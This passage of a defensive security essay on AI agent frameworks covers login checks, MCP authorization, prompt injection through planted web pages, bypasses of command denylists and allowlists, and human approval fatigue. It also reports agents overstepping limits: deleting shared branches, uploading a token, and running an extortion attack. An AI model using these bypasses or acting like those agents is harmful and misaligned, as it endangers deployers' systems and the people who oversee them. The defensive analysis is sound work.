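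A strict default in the framework takes maintainers' time and adds work for every user, including those who were never in danger. A loose default leaves deployers who missed the warning exposed to attack, along with people whose data is on their servers and who had no say. Many maintainers have little money for security work. An early version of OpenClaw's security policy described the project as "a labor of love" with no budget to pay for vulnerability reports. Larger companies sometimes help, as when Microsoft (2025) contributed engineering hours and automated checks to LangChain. Companies can also protect their paying customers first. In 2023 Anyscale applied a fix on its own servers for customers who ran Ray there, while users of the free version had to upgrade and secure their own networks.

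On present evidence, the framework should supply secure network defaults. Ruflo changed its configuration in a day, Anyscale eventually added the login it had resisted, and developers probably don't benefit from exposing a server to the public by accident. Whether the framework should also isolate execution by default is less clear, because nobody has shown how many users this would inconvenience or how many would turn it off.

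Several measurements would help. Researchers could scan the internet to compare the share of open servers among installations from before and after a default changed, and Ruflo is an obvious candidate. They could also search public code to count the projects that contain PraisonAI's example with its address and calculator unchanged. A framework that turned isolation on by default could record, with users' consent, how many switched it off within a month and what they were trying to do. A strict default would seem to cause little trouble if most users kept it. If most disabled it, the default would protect few people, and maintainers would do better to make isolation easier to use.

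## Whether requiring a login closes the hole

A server that requires a password or token before doing anything else blocks everyone without one, however they word their prompts. A token check would have stopped the AgentScope demonstration at its first step, along with the attacks on Ray's job interface and PraisonAI's open example. The best-documented real attacks on this kind of software, those on Ray and Langflow, all used routes that required no login.

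The check also takes little effort to add, and it protects against flaws nobody has found yet, because an attacker who can't get past the login can't reach the faulty code behind it. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), a security company's report on attacks against Langflow, puts the median time organisations take to install a patch at about 20 days, while the first attackers it describes needed less than a day.

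### How a server decides whom to answer

A server's listening address determines who can connect. Listening only on loopback (127.0.0.1) takes no extra work and blocks connections from other machines, but it doesn't identify who is connecting. Any program on the machine can still connect, including a web browser showing an untrusted page.

The client program sends, with each request, a token that identifies the caller. Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so a thief who copies one from an environment variable can pose as its owner.

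The server also has to apply the login check to the right routes. A route is a web address, such as `/query`, connected to one function in the server's code. Some developers attach the check to each route separately, and any route they forget stays open, as happened in Langflow. Others put one check in front of all routes and list the exceptions. An exception that is too broad then leaves a gap, as happened in AutoGen Studio.

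A server can also try to recognise requests from hostile web pages. When code in a page contacts another site, the browser normally adds an `Origin` header that names the site the page came from, and the server can refuse requests from sites that aren't on its approved list. This works because browsers don't let pages forge the header, but other programs can set it to anything or leave it out.

### The login rules for MCP servers

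The current version of the Model Context Protocol took effect on July 28. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how a client gets access to a protected tool server over HTTP:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with directions to an authorization server, which handles logins.
2. The client opens a browser window, where the user approves the access.
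3. The authorization server issues a token for that one tool server. The token carries a list of permissions called scopes, such as permission to read files.
4. The client attaches the token to every later request. The tool server must confirm that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this tool server.

A tool server must not accept tokens meant for another server or pass along the tokens it receives, so a malicious server can't collect a user's token and use it elsewhere. If a request needs a scope the token lacks, the server should refuse the request and name the missing scope. The client can then request that scope.

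The July revision also tightened the second step by requiring clients to check which authorization server a reply came from (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This guards against "mix-up" attacks, in which a client confuses one authorization server with another. The maintainers consider such attacks more common in MCP than elsewhere, because a single client deals with many servers.

These login rules are optional. A server that supports logins over HTTP "should" follow the specification, which in standards language is a strong recommendation. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the part of the standard that covers web connections, also recommends but does not require that servers use authentication and that local servers listen on loopback. It requires servers to check the `Origin` header, but they must reject a request only if the header is present and wrong, so a script that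 sends no header can pass. A developer could therefore meet every mandatory rule and still publish a server that runs commands for anyone.

The specification also tells developers not to use this login process for servers in stdio mode, which take their credentials from the environment instead.

### Two flaws in Langflow

Langflow shows what a login check can and can't fix. People use it to build agents by connecting boxes on a screen, and they can edit the Python code behind each box, so running user-supplied code is part of the product. Within a year, outsiders reached that function by two routes.

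Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability tracker, describes the earlier flaw, which affected Langflow versions before 1.3.0. Langflow had a route that checked whether submitted code was valid. The function behind it passed the code to `exec`, and the route didn't require a login, so a stranger could run code on the server by submitting it for validation. Langflow responded by requiring users to log in to use that route.

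Requiring a login was a reasonable fix, because only someone editing an agent needs to have code checked, and that person should have an account. On May 5, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, under the name "Langflow Missing Authentication Vulnerability".

The second flaw, CVE-2026-33017, became public on March 17, 2026. Langflow lets an agent's owner publish it as a "public flow", such as a website chatbot, which visitors use without an account. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026) explains that the route for starting a public flow had an optional field for a whole flow definition. If the caller sent one, the server built that flow instead of the stored one. The definition could contain Python code, which the server passed to `exec` while still assembling the flow.

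An attacker needed a cookie with any value and the identifier of one public flow, which often appears in a shared link. The attack didn't involve a language model, so the attacker didn't have to manipulate one. It worked in all six of the reporter's runs on version 1.7.3.

Requiring a login on this route would have shut out the visitors it was built for. OSV therefore recommends removing the field instead. Visitors can then still message the chatbot, but they can't give it code to run, because a public flow can run only the definition its owner saved.

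The two cases come close to a natural experiment, since they involved the same product and the same dangerous function but differed in whether the route was meant to be public. Requiring a login was the right fix for the route that wasn't. Because the other route was meant to work without a login, Langflow had to change what the server would accept from public users.

A login could have blocked the second attack for any deployer willing to give up public flows, so the comparison is imperfect. Sysdig advised owners without a patch to restrict access to the route or disable public flows, and told everyone to put Langflow behind an authenticated proxy, a gateway that checks callers first. This is a good solution for a company that uses Langflow only internally.

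Langflow's `AUTO_LOGIN` setting, which was on by default, also weakened its logins by letting anyone who could reach the server obtain an administrator's token without a password. An attacker who found no public flow could use this token to create one. The token would presumably also have satisfied the login check that Langflow added in 2025, so on a server with the default setting, the check may have stopped only attackers who hadn't first requested a token.

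Another flaw in the public route emerged in July. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-13448* (2026) describes a function that used a denylist meant to keep code-running components out of public flows. The list omitted several agents that run code, so strangers could execute code through the route without logging in. The flaw affected versions up to 1.10.1.

The records for the March flaw list either 1.8.2 or 1.9.0 as the first safe version. The difference hardly matters now, because a deployer needs 1.10.2 or later to fix both the March and July flaws.

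### How soon attackers arrive

The March advisory appeared at 20:05 UTC on the 17th, and within hours Sysdig set up decoy servers running vulnerable versions of Langflow with several cloud providers. The first attempt to exploit the flaw came at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after publication. By 20:55, less than 25 hours after publication, an attacker was copying a server's environment variables. The same attacker searched for configuration files and read the secrets in them.

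Sysdig recorded attacks from six internet addresses in 48 hours. Four sent identical code from a scanning tool and probably belonged to one operator. The other two used custom scripts and sent stolen data to the same machine, so they may also have shared an operator. Because the targets were decoys, the observations show how quickly attackers moved but not how many real servers they took over.

The attackers probably needed less skill than Sysdig's account suggests. Sysdig stresses that no public exploit code existed at the time and that attackers worked from the advisory's description. But OSV's copy of the advisory, last modified eleven minutes after publication, includes a complete working request, and the attackers may have had to do little more than adapt it.

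CISA added the Langflow flaw to its list on March 25 and gave federal agencies until April 8, three weeks after the first attacks, to deal with it. GCVE's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) shows an EPSS forecast of about 96% for November, compared with about 0.06% for AgentScope's flaw. Both flaws let an outsider run code, but Langflow's was in a finished product and could be exploited with one request. An attack on AgentScope works only if a developer has built a suitable server and the model follows the attacker's instructions.

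*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an extortion attack that Sysdig believes an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent entered an exposed Langflow server through CVE-2025-3248, a flaw that had been public for about 15 months when the report appeared in July. It collected keys and passwords there, then attacked a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration entries and deleted the originals. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the entries by paying.

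An administrator account that the agent had created didn't work. The agent found the likely cause, rebuilt the account and sent the correction 31 seconds after the failed login. That is much faster than a person could do it, but it measures how fast the agent worked once it had access, and is weak evidence of how soon attackers reach a newly disclosed flaw.

Amazon reported a more relevant case in November. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attacker who told several AI agents to take control of universities' servers in East Asia. On one server, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. They wrote files to the server about 11 minutes after they first surveyed the application. CISA gave agencies three days to fix the flaw.

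If an attacker's agents can find new flaws in minutes, a deployer can't rely on patching in time, so keeping strangers away from the code matters more. The same campaign offers some evidence that logins help. On another university's server, the agents tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, and all of them failed. Amazon could read the agents' full history of prompts and output because the attacker's own server, which controlled them, had no login.

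### How many servers are exposed

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, tried to measure how many public AI services have known flaws. They looked for services affected by 233 remotely exploitable vulnerabilities in 21 open-source projects. They wrote a search pattern to recognise each project's web pages and ran the patterns through FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines. FOFA listed 353,211 matching services, of which 63,243 responded when contacted. The researchers judged 28,870 of these, or 45.6%, to have at least one of the flaws by comparing their version numbers with those listed in advisories.

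The figure is a better measure of outdated software than of missing logins. The researchers inferred the flaws from version numbers without attacking anything, so a service patched by hand would still count as vulnerable. Some of the flaws may also require an account. Three projects (Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify) made up 91.6% of the vulnerable services, and Ollama mainly runs models, with no agent attached. Still, all these services answered a stranger's request, and many disclosed their version number, which makes an attacker's search easier.

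Missing authentication is rare in the study's wider catalogue of 529 flaws, where it falls within a leftover group of nine access-control errors. But the researchers gave each flaw a single root cause, so they may have classified a case like Langflow's as code injection. A missing login may also affect far more machines than its share of the catalogue suggests, because attackers can scan for it automatically.

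### When a local address stands in for a login

Many developer tools listen on loopback and require no login, on the assumption that anything on the same machine can be trusted. Microsoft tested that assumption on its own AutoGen Studio with an attack called AutoJack, which combined three weaknesses in the route AutoGen Studio used to connect to MCP servers.

The AutoGen Studio route accepted only connections whose `Origin` header named the local machine. Microsoft's researchers got past this check by having a browsing agent on the same machine open a malicious page. Code in the page then contacted AutoGen Studio over loopback.

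AutoGen Studio supported several login systems, but the code that enforced them skipped all MCP routes because the designers expected those routes to do their own checking. The MCP route did no such checking, so a developer who turned on the GitHub login, for example, protected the rest of the API but left this route open.

Finally, the route was supposed to start an MCP server, but it took the command and its arguments from the request's URL. It had no list of permitted programs, so it would start any program the caller named.

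To demonstrate the attack, the researchers built a small agent that summarised web pages and gave it the address of a malicious one. Within seconds, AutoGen Studio launched the calculator on the developer's desktop, under the developer's own account. The user had only asked for a summary. Opening the page was enough to trigger the attack, so the attacker didn't have to persuade the model to call a dangerous tool. Microsoft describes the browsing agent as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

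Microsoft's explanation of the first step is incomplete. A browser sets the `Origin` header according to the site that supplied the page, regardless of which machine the browser runs on, so a page from an outside site should normally have failed the check. Microsoft calls its test a controlled local proof of concept, and the researchers may have served the malicious page from the same machine. The wider warning still holds, because an agent that can run its own network code can put any name in the header.

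The vulnerable route never shipped in a released package. Microsoft searched the published version, 0.4.2.2, and did not find it, so the flaw could affect only people who built AutoGen Studio from its development code during a limited period. The maintainers put MCP routes behind the normal login check. They also made the server store the command in advance under a random identifier, so a caller can no longer put a command in the connection URL.

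A login on the MCP route would probably have stopped AutoJack, because the malicious page had no token. Other projects have also made the mistake of treating a local address as proof of identity. Several were vulnerable to DNS rebinding, which exploits the system that translates site names into network addresses. The victim's browser loads a page from a domain the attacker owns, and the attacker then makes that domain point to 127.0.0.1, the victim's own machine. Because the domain name hasn't changed, the browser lets the page communicate with a service on that machine.

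Ray had this problem, recorded as CVE-2025-62593. It tried to keep web pages out by rejecting requests labelled as coming from a browser, but in Firefox and Safari a page's code could change that label. A malicious site could therefore run the attacker's program on the computer of a visiting developer who ran Ray locally. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw and also introduced Ray's optional tokens.

AgenticSeek, an assistant that people run on their own computers, accepted queries from any network without a login, and its model could turn them into shell commands, according to Rapid7's entry for CVE-2026-72776. Its list of blocked commands was incomplete. The server's settings also allowed browsers to use it from any site's pages. Limiting the server to loopback would therefore not have been enough, because a web page open on the same computer might still have been able to send it a query.

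### Accounts that anyone can open

A login also does little if strangers can register. Mascellino (2026), in *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands*, describes CVE-2026-41679, a maximum-severity (10) flaw in Paperclip, a platform for managing groups of agents. Paperclip required users to log in, but anyone could create an account without confirming an email address. A new user could then request a powerful long-term key and approve the request themselves.

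With that key, the attacker could import a "company", which is a bundle of agents and settings. Only administrators could create a company directly, but the import route had a weaker check. One of the imported agents could use a legitimate feature that starts a program on the server. The attacker then only had to wake that agent to run a command with the server's rights.

Every request in this attack came from a user Paperclip had identified, so the failure was in authorization. Paperclip fixed it by requiring administrator rights to import a new company. OpenClaw's advisories suggest that such errors are common, since authorization bypass was the most frequent type.

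Paperclip could tighten its registration, but some agents exist to serve the public. A shop's support assistant has to answer anyone who opens an account, and often people who don't. If that assistant has an execution helper, requiring a login lets the shop record an account name and block repeat offenders, but an attacker can still send the assistant a message.

### Text that arrives after the login

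Even a perfect login on every route doesn't stop indirect prompt injection, because an employee who has logged in to a company agent can ask it to summarise a web page on which an attacker has planted instructions.

1. The server checks the employee's token, finds it valid and starts the agent.
2. The agent fetches the page. This is an outgoing request, so the server's login check doesn't apply to it.
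3. The framework adds the page's text to the conversation, where the model may follow the planted instructions and call a shell tool.
4. The framework runs the command with the server's rights, as part of the employee's session.

The login worked correctly at the only point where it applied, and the server's log would attribute the command to the employee.

MCP's tokens don't close the hole. If the shell tool is on a separate MCP server, the agent's client attaches the employee's token to the call, and the server verifies that the token is genuine and meant for it. A narrow scope can help, since a token that only permits reading files can't be used to delete them. But a user who needs a code-running tool will have a token that covers it, and the server can't tell from the token whether a particular command was prompted by the user or by a web page.

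AutoJack also began with a planted page, but the code in that page contacted the server directly, so a token would have helped. When planted text instead causes the model to use its tools, the request comes from the agent, which already has the token.

A deployer could also try to authenticate the content by letting the agent read only approved sites and email from known senders. This would reduce the number of people who can plant text, but a document's source doesn't establish who wrote every line of it. As Microsoft points out, an attacker can leave a malicious comment on a legitimate news site. A trusted colleague can forward an email from a stranger, and a customer with a valid account can put instructions in a support ticket that an employee's agent later reads.

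## The case for checking code before it runs

A planted instruction can get past a login, but it can't do harm until the agent turns it into a command or Python code. The framework has the complete text of that code before running it and can check it then. The same check works whether the text came from a stranger, a web page or a mistake by the model.

Such a check also takes little work to add. A developer can write it in the same language as the agent and include it in the next release, without containers or a second machine. The agent can keep running where the user's files and tools are, which matters for a coding assistant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about the company's coding agent, describes sandboxes as safe but laborious. Someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation.

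Checks can stop accidents as well as attacks. Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its agents overstepped their instructions. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a production database. No attacker was involved. A sandbox prevents such accidents only by withholding access that the agent may need for the rest of its job. A check can allow the access and still block a command that nobody requested.

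### The forms a check can take

- A text denylist searches the code for forbidden words or characters and runs it if there are none.
- A syntax-tree check first parses the code into a tree of calls, names and operators, then searches the tree for forbidden parts. Odd spacing or a stray comment doesn't confuse it, as it might a text search.
- A restricted interpreter runs the code with dangerous functions removed, such as Python without the function that opens files.
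- An allowlist of constructs accepts only listed operations, functions or commands and rejects everything else.
- Human approval shows the command to a person and waits for an answer.
- Model refusal relies on the model's training to keep it from writing a harmful command in the first place.

A developer who writes a denylist or removes functions from an interpreter has to think of everything dangerous in advance. With an allowlist, the developer only has to think of what the task needs. Forgetting an allowlist entry usually leads to a complaint from a user, while forgetting a denylist entry can lead to a break-in.

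### LangChain's repeated fixes

LangChain's calculator passed code written by the model to `exec`, a flaw recorded as CVE-2023-29374. Another LangChain component, PALChain, did the same on purpose. It asked the model to solve a problem by writing a Python program, then ran the program to get the answer. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023), dated July 3, records that an attacker could use PALChain to run any code.

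LangChain first responded by moving PALChain to a separate package, which it announced on July 31 in *Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental* (LangChain, 2023). It said elsewhere that the aim was to make the main package "leaner and safer". According to the vulnerability database Safety, PALChain left the main package in version 0.0.247. The move helped people who had installed LangChain for other reasons, since they no longer had the risky code on their machines. But LangChain promised "Zero changes to functionality" in its migration note, so PALChain was as dangerous as before for anyone who still used it.

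The developers also added a check on the generated code, but it didn't block every attack. NVD's *CVE-2023-44467 Detail* (2023), published in October, describes how attackers could bypass the July fix with Python's built-in import function, which the check didn't prohibit. The next fix failed too, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375* (2026) lists eight names that the check still permitted, including the same import function. Safety lists a third incomplete fix, tracked as CVE-2024-38459.

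### Three defences around one search filter

The developers of Semantic Kernel saw the danger in their hotel-search filter, which pasted a city name from the model into a line of Python. Microsoft, which disclosed this flaw (CVE-2026-26030) along with one in the framework's file-transfer functions, describes three defences:

1. The framework parsed the line and accepted it only if it was a lambda, Python's form for a short unnamed function. This ruled out import statements and class definitions.
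2. It searched the syntax tree for names on a denylist, such as `eval` and `open`.
3. It ran the lambda with Python's built-in functions removed.

The lambda rule checked the code's form, which is a poor guide to its effects because a lambda's body can be any expression, including one that calls functions. The denylist omitted several names the researchers needed. It also covered only one of Python's lookup notations, though the researchers didn't have to exploit that gap.

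Removing Python's built-in functions does not stop code from reaching powerful functions. Every value in Python is linked to its class, and classes are linked to one another, so code can start with an ordinary value and follow these links to powerful functions that other parts of the program have loaded. The restriction removes the convenient names for those functions, but the functions remain in the same process. Any restricted interpreter built inside an ordinary Python process has to deal with this problem.

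The fix relies mostly on allowlists. A filter may now contain comparisons, logic, arithmetic and literal values, may call only approved functions, and may refer by name only to the lambda's own parameter. A denylist of attributes remains as a fourth layer, but missing an attribute there matters less because an attack would also have to satisfy the allowlists.

The default filter only had to compare a hotel's city with a string, so an even simpler option was to use an ordinary function without `eval`. The city would then have stayed data, and there would have been no code to check.

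### More failed denylists

The shell tool in MS-Agent, a framework from ModelScope, used a function called `check_safe()` to check each command against a denylist of dangerous patterns. *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, explains that an attacker could get past this check, for example by planting text in a document the agent was summarising. CERT/CC notified ModelScope of the flaw, CVE-2026-2256, on January 15 and published the notice on March 2, having received no patch or reply from ModelScope. CERT/CC advised replacing the denylist with a strict allowlist and isolating the tool.

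SecurityWeek reports that MS-Agent had six layers of validation and was still vulnerable, according to Itamar Yochpaz, who found the flaw. One weakness he described was that the tool trusted language interpreters. A shell filter that permits an interpreter in effect permits whatever that interpreter can run.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-486* (2026) describes CVE-2026-39888, a flaw with a severity score of 9.9 in PraisonAI's code-running tool. The tool had two modes with separate denylists. The direct mode ran code inside the agent's process and blocked more than 30 attribute names, while the default "sandbox" mode ran code in a new process and blocked only 11. An attacker could combine four attributes that the sandbox mode did not block to recover the functions that the tool had removed, then run commands on the host. The developers evidently knew that some of these attributes were dangerous, since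 they had put them in the direct mode's denylist. The advisory says that list included all four, but the copy it prints has only three. Version 1.5.115 fixed the flaw.

A denylist can also fail because it omits a single character. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-113663* (November 5, 2026) describes such a flaw in the agent framework ag2, whose ShellAdapter component filtered commands but didn't block line breaks. A shell treats a line break as the end of a command, so an attacker could add a second command after a permitted one. Version 1.1.1 of ag2 fixed the flaw, and nobody is known to have exploited it. The record also lists a related product, `autogen`, but gives no fixed version for it.

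Deployers who write their own lists do no better. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) examined a denylist that an open-source project's developers had written to stop Claude Code from displaying a file of environment variables, and found that the list blocked only a small proportion of the commands that could display the file. Such lists have been a problem for years. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-257* (2026) describes a similar bypass in version 0.5.1 of AutoGPT, an early agent. A 2026 survey found weaknesses in the command protections of 10 of 11 popular open-source agents, according to Security Affairs' *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents*.

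### Two readings of the same text

These failures occur because a checker interprets text by its own rules and then passes the same text to a shell or to Python, which follows different rules. In ag2, the filter treated two shell commands as one. Semantic Kernel's check parsed the Python correctly but did not account for everything the code could reach.

Allowlists also have this problem if the checker misreads a command's text. In February, OpenClaw patched three ways around its command allowlist in three days, treating each as a separate bug. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traces all three to the assumption that parsing a command's text is enough to establish what it will do. Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes another case, in which some commands took a path through the parser that could skip the allowlist check.

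Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, measured the gap directly. The experiment gave each command to the unmodified checkers of eight coding agents. It also ran the command in Bash, a common Linux shell, inside an isolated container, and recorded which programs started and which files changed. A checker failed if it allowed a command whose recorded effects broke the policy. Li traced the failures to 17 causes, most of them at one of three points:

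- **Parsing.** A fault in a widely used Bash parser hid a second command from two of the agents' checkers.
- **Arguments.** Some tools for inspecting files can also write files or start programs when given certain arguments. Every checker let some of these uses through, from 9 to 47 of the 55 test cases.
- **Confinement.** In OpenAI's Codex, a rule that allowed a command also switched off the read-only sandbox for it. The sandbox had prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases, but with the allow rules in place, 39 of them would have run outside it.

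Li then had two models operate the eight agents. Prohibited effects occurred with all 16 combinations of agent and model, including 14 in which the agent had restrictive rules. Li asked for the commands directly in the prompts, so the trials show that a model can reach the gaps but not how often a planted web page would cause a model to do so. Li reported the new flaws on November 22 and gave the vendors 90 days before publishing details.

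### Taking the shell out

One class of disagreement disappears if the program never calls a shell. Suppose an agent counts the lines in a file whose name the model supplies. If a developer builds the string `"wc -l " + name` and gives it to a shell, an odd file name can become a second command. If the developer instead passes the list `["wc", "-l", name]` without a shell, the operating system delivers the name to the program as a single argument, whatever characters it contains. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-461* (2026), an entry on another PraisonAI flaw, recommends argument lists for this reason.

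Passing arguments as a list doesn't make the receiving program safe. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-59585* (2026) describes another PraisonAI function, which placed Python code inside a shell command and escaped only some of the special characters, so the shell could act on the code before Python started. An argument list would fix that, but the function exists to run Python, and anyone who controls the Python can still use it to start other programs. The fix would matter most if the developers also checked the Python, because an attacker could otherwise use the shell to bypass that check. An argument list also doesn't stop an inspection tool from writing files when it is given the wrong argument.

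### Strict allowlists over a small language

Defenders of checking can reply that most of these failures involve denylists, or checkers that try to handle a whole language. A small language is easier to check. Li's checker, ShellPlan, accepts only a strict subset of Bash. It converts each command once into a plan, which lists the programs to run and their arguments, then checks the plan and runs it without a shell. No other program interprets the original text, so a command can't be interpreted one way when it is checked and another when it runs. For 20 common utilities, ShellPlan also specifies which options and how many file names are acceptable.

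ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 attack commands. In an experiment with ten models, attacks succeeded in 0 of 90 runs with ShellPlan and in 62 of 90 without it. The check typically took about a thousandth of a second per task. Li designed both the defence and most of the attacks, but ShellPlan also did well in a test on recorded sessions, with the protocol fixed in advance. Of 348 commands that it admitted there, five updated a Git index file in a way the design expects, and none of the others broke the read-only policy.

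ShellPlan also rejects legitimate work. Agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with it and 93 without. The six strongest models still completed 56 of 60, so the loss fell mostly on smaller models, which were worse at finding another way after a rejection. Forty of the tasks were designed to ask for unsupported syntax, so the loss might be smaller in ordinary use. In recorded sessions, ShellPlan admitted 75% of read-only steps in one collection but none of 108 in another, because every command in the second began by changing directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support, though that looks fixable.

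Getting an allowlist right also takes work. Two rounds of auditing found 14 security problems in versions of ShellPlan earlier than the one Li tested.

### Estimating danger with CARE

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, take a more permissive approach. CARE accepts ordinary shell commands and estimates how dangerous each one is:

1. It rewrites the command in a standard form, undoing common disguises without running anything.
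2. It assigns four scores from 0 to 1. They cover the kind of command, the files it touches, its resemblance to 139 known attack patterns, and suspicious structure.
3. It adds the scores with fixed weights: 0.3 × kind + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure.
4. It allows a command with a total below 0.15 and blocks one with 0.35 or more. In between, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough, and otherwise asks a language model to decide.

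For example, one test command set a hidden script to run when the shell closed. It scored 0.6 for its kind and 0 for everything else, for a total of 0.18. The language model classified it as dangerous, and CARE blocked it.

On 549 test commands, CARE caught 75.91% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked three of the safe ones (0.91%). It took 2.32 milliseconds on average. A language model used alone as the judge caught 67.27% of the dangerous commands and wrongly blocked 11.25% of the safe ones.

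Liu and colleagues also had a model write 600 commands in response to malicious requests, and ran them in a container. Without a guard, 74.83% of the commands succeeded. CARE's fixed rules, set to block every doubtful case, cut the success rate to 37.33%. Adding the language model raised it to 52.50%, because the model approved commands that the rules had flagged. The same model had written the commands, which may be why it approved them.

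This is a real improvement against accidents, since an agent that makes a mistake isn't trying to evade the check. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 24% chance of getting through, five attempts would give about a 75% chance that at least one did. A skilled attacker could do better by testing commands against CARE's public code first. Liu and colleagues tested fixed sets of commands, not attackers who adapt, and they describe CARE as partial risk reduction to use alongside a sandbox. CARE also examines each command separately, so it can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps.

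### Where soundness ends

A check is sound if it never admits code that breaks the policy. A developer can achieve this for a small language by listing every construct and working out what it does. It is much harder for a full programming language, because Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will do some particular thing when it runs. A check on Python can still be sound if it rejects every program it can't analyse, but it would reject many useful programs, because Python code can assemble names and even new code while it runs.

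An execution helper makes this worse, because it is meant to run programs nobody has foreseen. A model that analyses a spreadsheet needs to open files, load libraries and define functions, and an allowlist that permits all of this gives an attacker many operations to exploit.

ShellPlan's results show a limit of checking commands before they run. Its guarantee excludes `pytest`, `make` and `npm`, which run whatever code a project contains. When Li permitted `pytest` in the recorded sessions, 44 of 398 admitted commands broke the read-only policy, again not counting the expected Git updates, and all 44 were `pytest` runs. The checker had read each command correctly, but the command didn't contain the code that `pytest` would run.

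### Relying on the model to refuse

Some recent models are good at refusing planted instructions without any checker. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an average of 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the company's newest models, even with the permission checks turned off. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19.03% succeeded. The attackers had optimised their text against an older Claude model, so none of the models in this comparison faced attacks tailored to them.

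Direct requests gave less reassuring results. In Li's trials, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash declined to use the shell in 9 of 46 attacks, and GPT-5.6 Luna never declined. Many of the commands looked like routine file inspection, which gave a model little reason to refuse. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models refused in their reply but made the forbidden tool call anyway. A deployer who relies on refusal therefore has to test it on tool calls, and again whenever the model changes.

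### How carefully people review requests

A person can judge whether a command makes sense for the task, which a parser can't. But Anthropic found that Claude Code's users accepted 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that rate is weak evidence by itself, and the company ran an experiment. While 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

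The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with real data. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval as the default. Even so, 13.6% leaves a lot of room for error.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who reviewed code carefully and 67% among the rest, which was not a significant difference. It was higher among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). That gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each developer used agents, though a survey can't establish its cause.

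In another study of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of respondents believed they read permission requests carefully, while 76.6% said they took extra care over requests to write, delete or gain privileges. This suggests that people might pay more attention if they were asked less often, and only about serious actions.

There is also evidence that reviewers' attention fades over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects over the same period. The reviews were of finished code, not commands waiting to run.

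Even an attentive reviewer may not have enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effects on files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it authorises any code inside the script.

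The approval step can also have flaws. In Strands Agents Tools, a set of ready-made tools for agents, the model could turn off human consent for shell commands, according to thenote.app's *CVE-2026-18733*. Version 0.8.0 fixed this.

### Automated reviewers

Users often have to choose between repeated permission requests and automated review they can't inspect, according to research cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews each risky action by comparing it with what the user asked for. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, so text planted in those documents can't reach the model directly. Auto mode also ignores user rules that allow any Python program to run, because those programs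 would otherwise skip the review.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It did somewhat worse on real mistakes in an earlier test by Anthropic, where it missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but treated a vague request, such as "Clean up the PR", as permission for a drastic step. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

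Auto mode suits a developer whose agent might misbehave or read a malicious page. It offers less protection on a public server, where a user may ask for a command that steals the server's keys.

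## The case for isolating the code that runs

A command can't steal the server's keys if the process that runs it has no keys and no way to reach them. A developer who relies on isolation assumes that any code the model writes may be hostile, and limits what the code can touch instead of trying to judge it. The limits apply even to code that a checker never sees, such as the scripts that a test run starts. In Li's experiment, Codex's read-only sandbox stopped file changes that the command checkers missed.

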